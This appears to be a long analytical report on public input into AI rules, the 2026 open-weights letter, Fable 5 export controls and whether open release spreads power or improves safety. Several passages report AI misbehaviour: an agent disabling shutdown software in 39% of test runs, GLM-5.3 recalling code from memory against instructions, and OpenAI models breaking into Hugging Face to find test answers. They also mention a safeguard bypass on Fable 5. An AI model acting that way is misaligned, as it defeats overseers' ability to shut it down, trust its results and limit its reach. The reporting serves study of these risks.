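A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers could not balance the sample by race using the company's records. They also screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because such participants had produced poor data in a trial run. The participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They wrote 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers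 then removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and demands that training could not meet, which left 275 statements.

To choose among these, the researchers did not simply count votes. Software sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, and each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus":

score = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

If 90% of one group and 85% of the other agree, the score is 0.765. If 95% of one group but only 40% of the other agree, the score falls to 0.38. If the first group is twice as large as the second, about 77% of all participants still support that lower-scoring statement. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. This set the cut-off at 0.723.

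*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this kind of process is a form of majority rule. The multiplication reduces this problem, since either group can block a statement it strongly dislikes. But it protects only minorities that are large and distinctive enough to form their own group, and here there were just two groups. The method also doesn't resolve conflicts between popular principles, and Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

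About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested and did equally well in language and mathematics. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept that it was real, while the other model refused to answer.

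The exercise had little direct effect on Anthropic's products. According to Ovadya and colleagues, Anthropic used one clause in training a model that it released. They rate the exercise at L1. It could have reached L2 if Anthropic had specified in advance how it would edit the public's principles and on what grounds it could reject them.

Two years later, OpenAI ran an exercise of similar size, described in *Collective alignment* (2025), in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, and agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience. OpenAI's staff turned some of these disagreements into proposed changes to the Model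 Spec, then adopted some proposals, postponed others and set others aside. They did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI also said that a change was less likely to succeed the higher the rule stood in its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

Citizens' assemblies involve far fewer people but give them more time. For the Swiss assembly in November 2025, the EPFL AI Center wrote to 7,000 randomly selected addresses. It drew 40 people from the 177 who volunteered, weighting the draw so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views. The weighting lowered the share with a university-level education to 37.5%. The members learned about AI on the first day, deliberated over two weekends and wrote 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. EPFL AI Center's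 *Citizen's Assembly on AI* presents the report as a "compass" for policymakers, so the assembly's role was advisory.

A European panel that ended in November 2026 had a similar role. Its members spent three months on the health of democracy, with AI as one of several topics, and the European Commission said their recommendations would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

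| Exercise | Participants | Selection | What became of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults | Sample matched on age, gender, income and region | A research model, and one clause in a released model's training |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Recruited from varied backgrounds, English readers only | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 residents | Weighted random draw from 177 volunteers | 20 proposals, as advice |
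| European panel, 2026 | About 150 EU citizens | Random selection from all 27 member states | 23 recommendations, as advice |

These exercises represent the public better than an open community does, but they give participants no more power over developers. The companies also chose the questions. Anthropic and OpenAI both asked how a chatbot should behave, and neither asked whether to build the next model or release the weights.

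Some proposals go further. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, suggests that a council of 100 randomly selected Americans serve for two years and choose three constitutions for AI models. A developer would have to train a model on one of the three to win federal contracts that require it. Developers could refuse and forgo those contracts, so the council would have real but limited power. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* calls for a permanent British assembly, which would at least not depend on a company or minister deciding to hold one.

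### The July 2026 letter

These exercises were small compared with the companies' own campaign over open models. On 24 July 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published an open letter in support of open-weight models. The American government was then considering a ban on Chinese models after the release of Kimi K3, but the letter does not mention China.

In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories claim that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions use advanced models without training their own. They expect open weights to increase competition in models, chips and services, and to give customers more freedom to change supplier and control their own data. On safety, they argue that defenders need models as capable as those of attackers, that outsiders can find faults in a model they can examine, and that a few closed models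 would be "single points of failure". They admit that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

They ask policymakers for four things:

- more access to computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and tests
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- targeted rules against unlawful copying from closed models, with no broad limits on distillation.

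There were 25 signatories at first:

- hardware makers: Nvidia and Dell
- developers of open-weight models: Meta, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Arcee AI and Reflection
- software, cloud and security companies: Microsoft, IBM, Box, ServiceNow, CrowdStrike, Palantir, Telnyx, Replit and Perplexity
- investors: Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator and Emergence Capital
- others: Hugging Face, Arena, the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, the American Innovators Network and Mariana Minerals.

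At least five of the 25 companies that signed the open-weights letter (IBM, Meta, Dell, Hugging Face and ServiceNow) are members of the AI Alliance. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of the signatories sold access to a closed frontier model of its own and that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed.

Google and OpenAI then signed the letter over the weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists about 270 names, including Amazon, Intel, AMD and SpaceX, but not Anthropic or the AI Alliance itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a reply that opposed a ban but disputed the letter's claims about safety.

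The long list of signatories shows how widely the industry shares this position, but it is weak evidence of what the public wants, since nearly all of them are companies, investors or technical organisations. In the Swiss survey, 70% of respondents wanted public authorities to strictly control AI development, and only 10% had much trust in technology companies to develop and use AI responsibly.

### Commercial interests on both sides

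Axios argues that a company's source of income helps predict its view of open weights. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, applies this argument to the letter. Nvidia gains from every extra model that needs its chips. Replit, which builds software tools on other companies' models, gains from lower prices. OpenAI may fear a government that decides which models companies can sell. A month earlier, the government had effectively forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

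Critics also accuse the closed developers of using safety warnings to protect their sales. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are spending huge sums while cheaper rivals catch up, and warns against letting the two companies form a "safety cartel". Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that they called for slower development just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them on price. Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are also genuine.

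The timing gives the charge some support. In September, Mozilla, which signed the letter and so has a side in the dispute too, estimated that the best open-weight models were only a little over four months behind the leading closed American ones, so the commercial threat is serious. But the companies' positions only roughly follow from how they make money. OpenAI signed a letter in favour of its competitors' products, and Anthropic opposed a ban that would have removed some of its cheapest rivals.

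Even if everyone's position matched their financial interest, that would not show that their arguments were wrong. A locksmith who profits from telling customers that their locks are weak is sometimes right. If a financial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute both Nvidia's case for open weights and the closed developers' case against them, leaving the question of risk unanswered.

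A company's interests matter most when others cannot check its claims. If a developer withholds a model because its own tests found it dangerous, outsiders cannot repeat the tests, and it makes sense to ask what else the developer gains from withholding it. Anyone can check whether fine-tuning removes a downloaded model's safeguards, so the speaker's motives hardly matter for that claim. Statements against a company's interest deserve extra weight, such as the concession by Nvidia and its co-signatories that a developer cannot recall a released model.

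A conflict of interest is a stronger reason to stop companies from writing the rules than to ignore their arguments. Von Thun's main complaint is that companies that profit from a particular answer should not decide how much risk is acceptable or who may compete, even if the danger is real. The same objection applies to a trade association that sells seats on its policy committee.

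## Does open release spread power?

Nobody outside Moonshot had a vote on Kimi K3, but a hospital or university with enough hardware can now run the model without Moonshot's permission. Supporters of open release think this freedom can make up for some of the missing votes. In their July 2026 letter, Nvidia and its co-signatories wrote that competition keeps AI's gains "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". The argument runs roughly as follows:

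1. Advanced AI gives power to whoever controls it.
2. A few companies now control it.
3. Publishing a model's weights passes some of that control to other people.
4. The more widely people hold this power, the less likely anyone is to abuse it.

Whoever controls a model can decide who may use it and at what price, how it behaves, and whether a better one will follow. They can also use it to gain an advantage that others lack. Open release affects some of these powers much more than others.

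### What a few companies control

Advanced AI confers power. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Claude Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work. Everyone else got Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stronger safeguards. A private company thus chose which organisations could use the stronger tool to look for flaws in their own systems.

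The seller of a closed model also controls what its customers may do with it, even in an emergency. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* gives the example of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, which an autonomous AI agent broke into in July 2026. The company's staff asked frontier models to help analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff finished the job with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that they could run on their own servers. The refusals don't show that the safeguards were a mistake, since they also hinder attackers.

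Whether only a few companies have this power depends on how good a model has to be. A few companies control the most capable models, but many others can get something nearly as good within a year. Rogin and Frankel report in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that Kimi K3 scored 57 on a widely used index of AI benchmarks in July, three points behind the best closed American model. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open Chinese models lag by four to seven months on tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws, down from six to ten months in 2025. A slightly weaker model is good enough for answering customers' questions, but a lead of a few months may matter a great deal in attacking or defending a computer network.

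### The Fable 5 cut-off

The clearest recent example of control over a closed model involved a government as well as a company. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government issued an export control directive on 12 June ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

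On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The controls had lasted 18 days. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after most customers had gone without it for about 19 days.

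The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless requests. This account comes from Anthropic itself. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) noted that it was still unclear how the company had met the government's concern about foreign users specifically.

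In the same month as the Fable 5 cut-off, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Open-weight models were not restricted in this way. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* points out that the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the day after the cut-off. A business that had downloaded it did not depend on any developer or ministry to keep it running. The US government could have told American hosting companies to stop offering the model, but copies on private servers would have been much harder to reach.

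AI Central's *The Undercut* claims that American firms' use of Chinese models "surged" while Fable 5 was unavailable. This is plausible, but the effect of Fable 5's absence is hard to separate from other causes. Chinese models had already held more than 30% of business traffic on one large platform every week since February, and GLM-5.2 was new and cheap.

Some commentators thought Anthropic was hypocritical. *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* (Constantin, 2026) argues that the company used the open-weights letter's argument in its own defense in June, then refused to sign the letter in July. This is only partly fair. Anthropic did object that other models could do the same things, but it also said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent legal process. It complained that this directive, which gave no details of the security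 concern, did not follow such a process.

The episode therefore supports the claim that a few people can take a closed model away from everyone at once. But the same central control let Anthropic install the new filter for every user, which would have been very useful if the bypass had been as dangerous as the government feared. Moonshot could not install a filter on copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

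### Who uses open-weight models, and at what price

If release moves control to other people, many of them should be using the released models. Most of the published figures come from OpenRouter, an American service that passes customers' requests to the model they choose and counts the tokens. Chinese models' share has risen steeply by every count. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) mentions an estimate of 63% for the first week of July, up from less than 10%. AI Central, citing CNBC, puts their share of business traffic a year earlier at 4.5%. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) takes a figure later than eWeek's from a congressional report.

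| Period | Measure on OpenRouter | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Chinese open-weight models, all tokens | 1.2% | Manhattan Institute |
| April 2026 | Chinese developers, all tokens | More than 45% | Manhattan Institute |
| June 2026 | Chinese models, business tokens | 46% at the peak | AI Central |
| July 2026 | Chinese models, US companies' tokens | About 60% | eWeek |
| August 2026 | Open-weight models, requests from the US | 60% | Uren |

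The jump between June and July is suspiciously large, probably because the two outlets counted different customers. OpenRouter is also a poor sample of the market. It attracts developers who like to compare prices, while a large company that has settled on Claude or ChatGPT usually buys from Anthropic, OpenAI or a cloud provider. The investor Tunguz found that open-weight models handled 69.1% of OpenRouter's tokens, though he says they still account for only a fraction of all AI use. But OpenRouter's figures exclude models that companies run on their own machines, so they miss the users who depend least on anyone else.

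Price explains much of the growth. DeepSeek V4 Flash costs $0.14 per million input tokens and GPT-5.5 costs $5, according to Fortune (2026). The two models aren't equally capable, but DeepSeek's larger V4-Pro, which scores about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks, costs about a twelfth as much. The discount is smaller still for the strongest open models. Govrin, in *Who Seeds the Intelligence, Seeds the Rules*, puts Kimi K3's price roughly 40% below those of its closed rivals.

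The congressional report gives a better idea of what companies do with these models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published it on 20 November, after investigating three American companies for seven months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) gives the details.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on American servers. One is part of an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb told the committees that closed models gave it "limited flexibility". It also told CNBC that its AI runs mainly on American models (Cheng, 2026, *China's cheap AI flood*).

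DoorDash, the food delivery company, had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models in a "non-trivial" way, which it defined as spending at least $5,000 on running them. Neither DoorDash nor Airbnb had paid a Chinese developer or had a contract with one. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public learned this only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

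These companies gained real control over the models. They chose where to run them, changed how they behave and did not need the developers' consent for each new use. But all three companies are large or well funded, and SpaceX bought Anysphere in August at a valuation of $60 billion. Their cases show that release can pass control from one set of big companies to another without giving any to the guests, drivers and programmers affected by the models. The committees chose the companies as illustrations, so the cases don't show who the typical user is.

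### Computing power, data and distribution

A well-known objection is that a working AI system needs much more than published weights. David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made it in *Why "open" AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, published in Nature in 2024. They argue that a small number of companies still hold most of the rest: the computing power, the large datasets and the labour to prepare them, the software that developers build with, and the channels through which products reach customers. People who download a model can adapt it, but they often have to rent what they lack from the same companies whose power openness was supposed to reduce. Those companies may even gain, because outsiders improve tools that fit the companies' products.

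Kimi K3 shows how far this is true of computing power. At 8 bits, or one byte, for each of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, which is 2,800 gigabytes. A common type of AI processor has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes

2,800 ÷ 80 = 35 processors

just to hold the model. That leaves no working memory, which the model needs to keep track of each conversation.

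Moonshot's published files are smaller, at 1.56 terabytes, because they use only about four and a half bits per parameter on average. They would fit on 20 processors, but these usually come in servers of eight, so running the model would take at least three servers, or 24 processors. Assuming each processor rents for 2 dollars an hour, this would cost about 420,000 dollars a year whether anyone uses the model or not. A university could afford that, but a village school or a small charity could not. Newer processors with more memory would reduce the number of machines needed, though each one costs more.

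Kimi K3 is an extreme case. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, needs about 30 gigabytes of memory and fits easily on a single processor of the same kind, but it is also much less capable.

Most users of a large open model never buy the hardware to run it, because hosting companies do that for them. A host can fill its machines with requests from thousands of customers and charge each one only for the tokens it uses. The developer of a closed model sets the price and terms, whereas any company with the servers can offer an open one. The Manhattan Institute names Amazon, Microsoft, Together AI and Fireworks as examples. Competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing. A customer unhappy with one host can also move the model, including a version it has fine-tuned, to another.

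This answers much of the objection about computing power, because being able to leave a provider helps even a customer who will never own a server. But Amazon and Microsoft are established companies, and every host has to buy chips from a small number of suppliers. theCUBE Research rates open weights highly for letting an organisation run and secure its own system, but warns that an organisation without the skill to do so has to outsource, which brings back some of the dependence it wanted to escape. Kimi K3's licence conditions for large hosts are a further limit, since a developer that can refuse or charge the biggest hosts keeps some control over the competition that makes its model cheap.

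Hosting also doesn't help people who want to train a new model. They still need the data and far more computing power than running an existing model requires, so the argument of Widder, Whittaker and West still holds for training.

### When the next release does not come

A downloaded model keeps working for as long as someone has the hardware, but it doesn't improve. Users who want something better have to wait for a developer to release it, and developers can decide to stop releasing models. *Open weights are quietly closing up* (2026), a blog post from May, argued that people could no longer take a supply of competitive open models for granted.

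Meta, a co-founder of the AI Alliance, released the Llama models, which "defined open weight AI in 2023 and 2024", in Fortune's words. It then replaced Llama with a new family, Muse, and withheld the weights of the first model, Muse Spark, which came out in April 2026. Meta published the weights of the small Muse Glimmer in August. By then Llama had fallen below 1% of the traffic in Fortune's figures, and Qwen had overtaken it as the most downloaded open family in the world. Developers who had built on Llama could keep their copies, but they had no right to the weights of later models.

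American open releases are voluntary and one-off, according to the Manhattan Institute, so developers cannot plan around them. The leading laboratories don't publish even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. These laboratories want an exemption from competition law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes granting it only to those that release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests of the risk. A laboratory could decline, but one that accepted would be committing to releases that developers could plan around, a commitment Meta never made.

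Chinese releases look more regular, but they depend on the government as well as the developers. In July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, notes that the most restrictive option was a ban on public release. In October it published *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, which describes China's new draft export controls as a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open-weight models.

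Users also can't count on future models being priced like today's. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the leading Chinese developers are running heavy losses, which state funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing help them to bear. New licences also require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. The committee treats this as a plan to make customers dependent and then charge them, but it could equally be that companies that have been giving a product away now need to earn money.

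### Spreading power or moving it

Many countries now build language models on open weights released by others. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* counts 50 government-backed language model projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 that disclose their approach, 17 start from scratch, 19 build on an existing open-weight model and four do both. Without open release, the 23 projects that use existing models would have needed a different starting point or might not exist. This is good evidence that open release helps governments that lack a domestic frontier developer.

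But the underlying model is often Chinese. Rakuten AI 3.0 was Japan's largest model when it came out in March 2026, and it received government money. It turned out to be built on DeepSeek V3, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*. Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, builds on Qwen. The Centre for Future Generations, which studies the question for Europe, warns that uncritical use of Chinese open models only replaces one dependency with another.

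The House committees compare the situation with Huawei and ZTE, whose cheap network equipment spread through rural America before Congress set aside $5 billion to remove it. Lawfare makes a similar comparison with Chinese telecoms in Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power over its network.

Telecoms equipment is an imperfect comparison because it needs parts, repairs and updates from its maker, while a file of weights does not. DoorDash told the committees that it could replace most of its Chinese models almost immediately, although one built into a larger system might take up to six months. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere has said it will look into dropping Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", which suggests that the company is not locked in. Uren finds the committees' account of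 the specific security risks "a bit handwavy" and thinks the greater danger is that American laboratories lose on price.

Beijing also cannot read what passes through a model on someone else's machine. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, told Semafor that the safety question is about who owns and operates the server. When Qwen handles an Airbnb customer's complaint on an American server, the complaint does not go to Alibaba.

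A developer still influences how a model behaves after releasing it. According to the Manhattan Institute, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as American models did, even when the center ran them from downloaded weights. Users can change some of this behavior by fine-tuning, but only if they know what to look for, and the training data that might help them are usually secret. Anyone who built on Composer 2 before the news about Kimi K2.5 came out would not have known to look for Chinese influence.

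Reliance on Chinese releases therefore gives thousands of companies and public bodies control over daily use, price and customisation, but it moves control over future models from a few American companies to a few Chinese ones. Those Chinese companies compete hard, and Tunguz describes the lead among open models passing from DeepSeek to MiniMax and Kimi and then to several others. But a single export rule could stop all of them from publishing at once, so having many Chinese suppliers offers little protection against a decision in Beijing. American suppliers are similarly exposed to decisions in Washington, as the events of June showed. Users in other countries are probably safer with access to both Chinese and American models than with either alone. That access doesn't give them the ability to make the next model, which projects that train a model jointly across countries aim to provide.

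### Many holders or few

Even if open release does spread power, people may still abuse it. A simple calculation shows why more holders can mean more danger. Suppose that each holder of some capability has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with it, independently of the others. With n holders, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

This comes to about 3% for three holders and 63% for a hundred. With a thousand it is almost certain.

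The calculation assumes that the other holders can neither stop nor deter the one who tries, which is wrong for many kinds of power. A company can overcharge its customers if it alone has an excellent model, and a state can gain a military advantage in the same way. Both kinds of power shrink when rivals get the same model, so spreading it is a real protection against them.

Wide access to a model gives little protection against a capability that lets one person do enormous harm no matter what everyone else has. In Anthropic's July reply to the open-weights letter, Amodei gives biology as the likely example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to reach everyone. A hospital's access to the same model would not offset the attacker's. The claim that wider access makes abuse less likely is therefore sound for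 economic and political advantage but weak for weapons of this type, and a single frontier model may provide both.

Defenders of openness reply that a few unchecked holders are a danger too. The calculation includes the number of disasters but not their size, and a company or government with no rival could do far more damage, for much longer, than one holder among a hundred. Amodei agrees with much of this. His main fear, ahead of misuse by criminals, is an authoritarian government that builds the most powerful models and uses them to gain permanent military superiority or repress its own people.

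However, he points out that such a government might train its most dangerous model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. Open release elsewhere would not prevent that. It would give other people a somewhat less capable model, which is better than nothing, but the government would probably have far more processors to run its own, and published weights do little to balance power in that case.

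Keeping a model closed doesn't keep its capabilities in a few hands for long, either. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic judged an earlier version, Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release. By September, an American developer had found that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattacks at a comparable level, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. The R Street Institute asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only "who can use it easily". In this case, the restriction delayed wider access by about five months. Defenders can use such a delay to repair their systems, but it is a poor basis for lasting control.

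The danger of leaving power with a few holders also depends on who can stop them. The US government stopped Anthropic three days after a launch, so there was some check on the company's power over Fable 5. But the government acted by letter, without giving specific reasons, and aimed the order at foreigners. A clearer legal process, like the one Anthropic asked for, would better protect American companies and voters. It would do less for a hospital in Nairobi or Lyon, where access to the model would still depend on a government that people there did not elect.

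## Does open release improve safety?

Supporters of open release also argue that it makes AI safer. They tend to run three claims together:

- Outsiders find faults in a model that they can inspect.
- Researchers need weights to study how models work.
- Defenders need models that they control.

Each claim needs its own evidence, because one can be true even if another is false. If a closed developer invited a thousand outsiders to test its model through an API, they would probably find many of the faults they would have found with the weights. But that testing would not help a company that has to investigate a break-in over a weekend and keeps getting refusals from the model.

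### The comparison with open source software

The claim that open release helps people find faults comes from the history of software. In *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*, the AI Alliance argued in 2024 that open source had historically been "a more secure approach to technology development" and still was. The Alliance wrote that people who have a model's weights can find and examine its vulnerabilities, and that what they learn improves the security of closed models too. It adds in its guide, on the page *Mozilla Foundation on Trustworthy AI*, that open source "proved to be the best way to make software itself secure".

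The Alliance supported its case with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, a 2023 letter with 1,821 signatures. Its signatories include the Alliance's Yann LeCun, then at Meta, the security expert Bruce Schneier, and Stefano Maffulli of the Open Source Initiative. They grant that malicious people can abuse open models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly, but they say this is equally true of proprietary technology. They also say that public access and scrutiny have made technology safer "time and time again", though they give no examples, and that they disagree about how developers should release open source AI. The letter is therefore better support for public scrutiny in general than for publishing the weights of any particular model.

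Anyone can read the source code of open-source software, and a reader who spots a mistake can point to the line and propose a fix. Typically, the maintainers check the fix and publish a new version, which users then install. Publishing code doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in a program that protects much of the world's web traffic, was in public code for about two years before anyone reported it in 2014. Still, developers have fixed a huge number of flaws this way.

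The comparison holds well for the parts of an AI system that are ordinary software, such as the program that runs the model or the tools that connect an agent to a calendar. It also holds for training data, which people can search for private records or leaked test questions. So the Alliance's argument is stronger for a release like Olmo 3, which includes the data and code, than for a typical open-weight model. The comparison is much weaker for weights, which were the Alliance's own example.

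People find most faults in a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does, which they can often do without the weights. Amazon researchers, for example, got past the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, whose weights Anthropic has never published. Even with the weights, nobody can read Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters and see which of them make it give dangerous advice.

Faults in a model's weights are also harder to repair than faults in code, because there is no line to correct. The developer has to train the model further, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, and then publish a new version. Outsiders can fine-tune a safer copy, but if a hundred groups each correct a different fault, nobody can reliably combine their work into one model the way software maintainers routinely combine changes to code.

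A new version also doesn't change the copies people have already downloaded. Ordinary software has a milder form of this problem, since many servers run outdated programs for years. But people who don't update their servers are usually the ones who get hacked, so they have a good reason to install the fix. When a model's flaw is that it helps with cyberattacks, the people most likely to keep the old version are those who want that help, and the harm falls on others.

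Outside scrutiny of Zhipu's GLM models, which the company sells abroad under the name Z.ai, has not led to a fix. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, which found that the model would help develop exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. Zhipu released the next version, GLM-5.3, in August, after a two-week delay for more safety testing. The security firm Irregular then gave it a range of offensive tasks and it refused none, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Zhipu had only weeks to respond to CAISI's findings, and it may not consider the model's compliance a fault, since professionals who test their own systems also need exploits.

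DeepSeek has a somewhat better record. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* describes an assessment of the company's V4.1 Flash by Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing. The model did better than earlier V4 versions in several tests, including scenarios that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. Open-weight developers can improve their models' behaviour between versions, though it is unclear whether outside criticism contributed to this improvement.

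### Research that needs weights

Fangcun's work is also an example of research that does not need weights. The group ran 34 evaluations through DeepSeek's public API and received no money, free computing or special access from the company. In one test, which the group could also have run on a closed model, an agent built on V4.1 Flash received a warning during a task that it was about to be shut down. The agent disabled the shutdown software in 39% of runs, but in only 2% when the researchers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown.

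The researchers raised a doubt about their own results that they could not settle through an API. The model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested, so it might behave differently in ordinary use. An API normally returns only the finished answer, but a researcher who runs the weights can also record the model's activations, the long lists of numbers its layers produce as it processes text. The researcher can look for a pattern that appears when the model treats a situation as a test, suppress that pattern, and repeat the experiment. If the 39% figure rose sharply, the original test would have understated the problem.

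Researchers also need a model's weights for experiments that change the model. They fine-tune copies to find out how much training it takes to undo a safeguard, or remove the refusals to measure what the model can do, as the Apertus team did before releasing its model. Closed developers can run these experiments on their own models, and some let customers do limited fine-tuning, but outsiders cannot freely choose what to change.

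Released weights stay the same, which makes safety tests easier to repeat. A company can change a hosted model or the filters around it, so a test run in March may give a different result in June. Anzen Research, a little-known group that audited Kimi K3, found that its measures of misaligned behaviour and persuasion differed several-fold between two configurations. Some of its results on refusals and knowledge reflected the hosting provider's filters as well as the model. Anzen published its logs and settings, so others can check these findings.

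CAISI avoided the problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. It first reproduced Zhipu's published scores on two benchmarks to make sure it had set the model up correctly. It warned that tests through Zhipu's API, or another company's, might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Even with the weights, outsiders may lack what they need to explain a result. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) covers Irregular's tests of Zhipu's newer model. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after Irregular told it not to. Its answers were correct, so a test that marked only the answers would have scored this as success. Researchers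 would need the training data to find out where the memorised code came from, and most open-weight developers do not release it.

Access schemes for closed models can replace much of this. When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it measured the abilities of the three closed models with the companies' outer filters switched off, which an ordinary customer could not have done. A developer could go further and let visiting researchers record activations or fine-tune a copy on its premises.

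But under any such scheme, the developer decides who gets access and what they may try, and it can withdraw the model. After an incident in July in which OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI (2026) engaged METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, to assess how the models had behaved. The groups are to publish their findings and the terms of their engagement. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted one of the models, an internal prototype, and restricted it from research access, so other scientists will struggle to replicate the groups' findings. Publishing the prototype's weights would be reckless, so a well-designed access scheme is probably the best outside researchers can hope for with models like this one.

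Much safety research doesn't require a model of that strength. Researchers can use a small open model to develop a method for reading activations, as long as someone later checks whether it works on larger models. That check is difficult when only the developer has the larger model.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, whose response is the best-known case of defenders relying on an open-weight model. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had accessed some internal datasets and several of the company's credentials. The company had found no evidence that the agent tampered with the models hosted for the public, and did not yet know who was behind the agent.

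OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day of the disclosure but did not realise until 20 July that its own models were the intruders, according to the timeline in Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. The next day it announced that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing their hacking ability with some safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models had broken in to look for the test answers.

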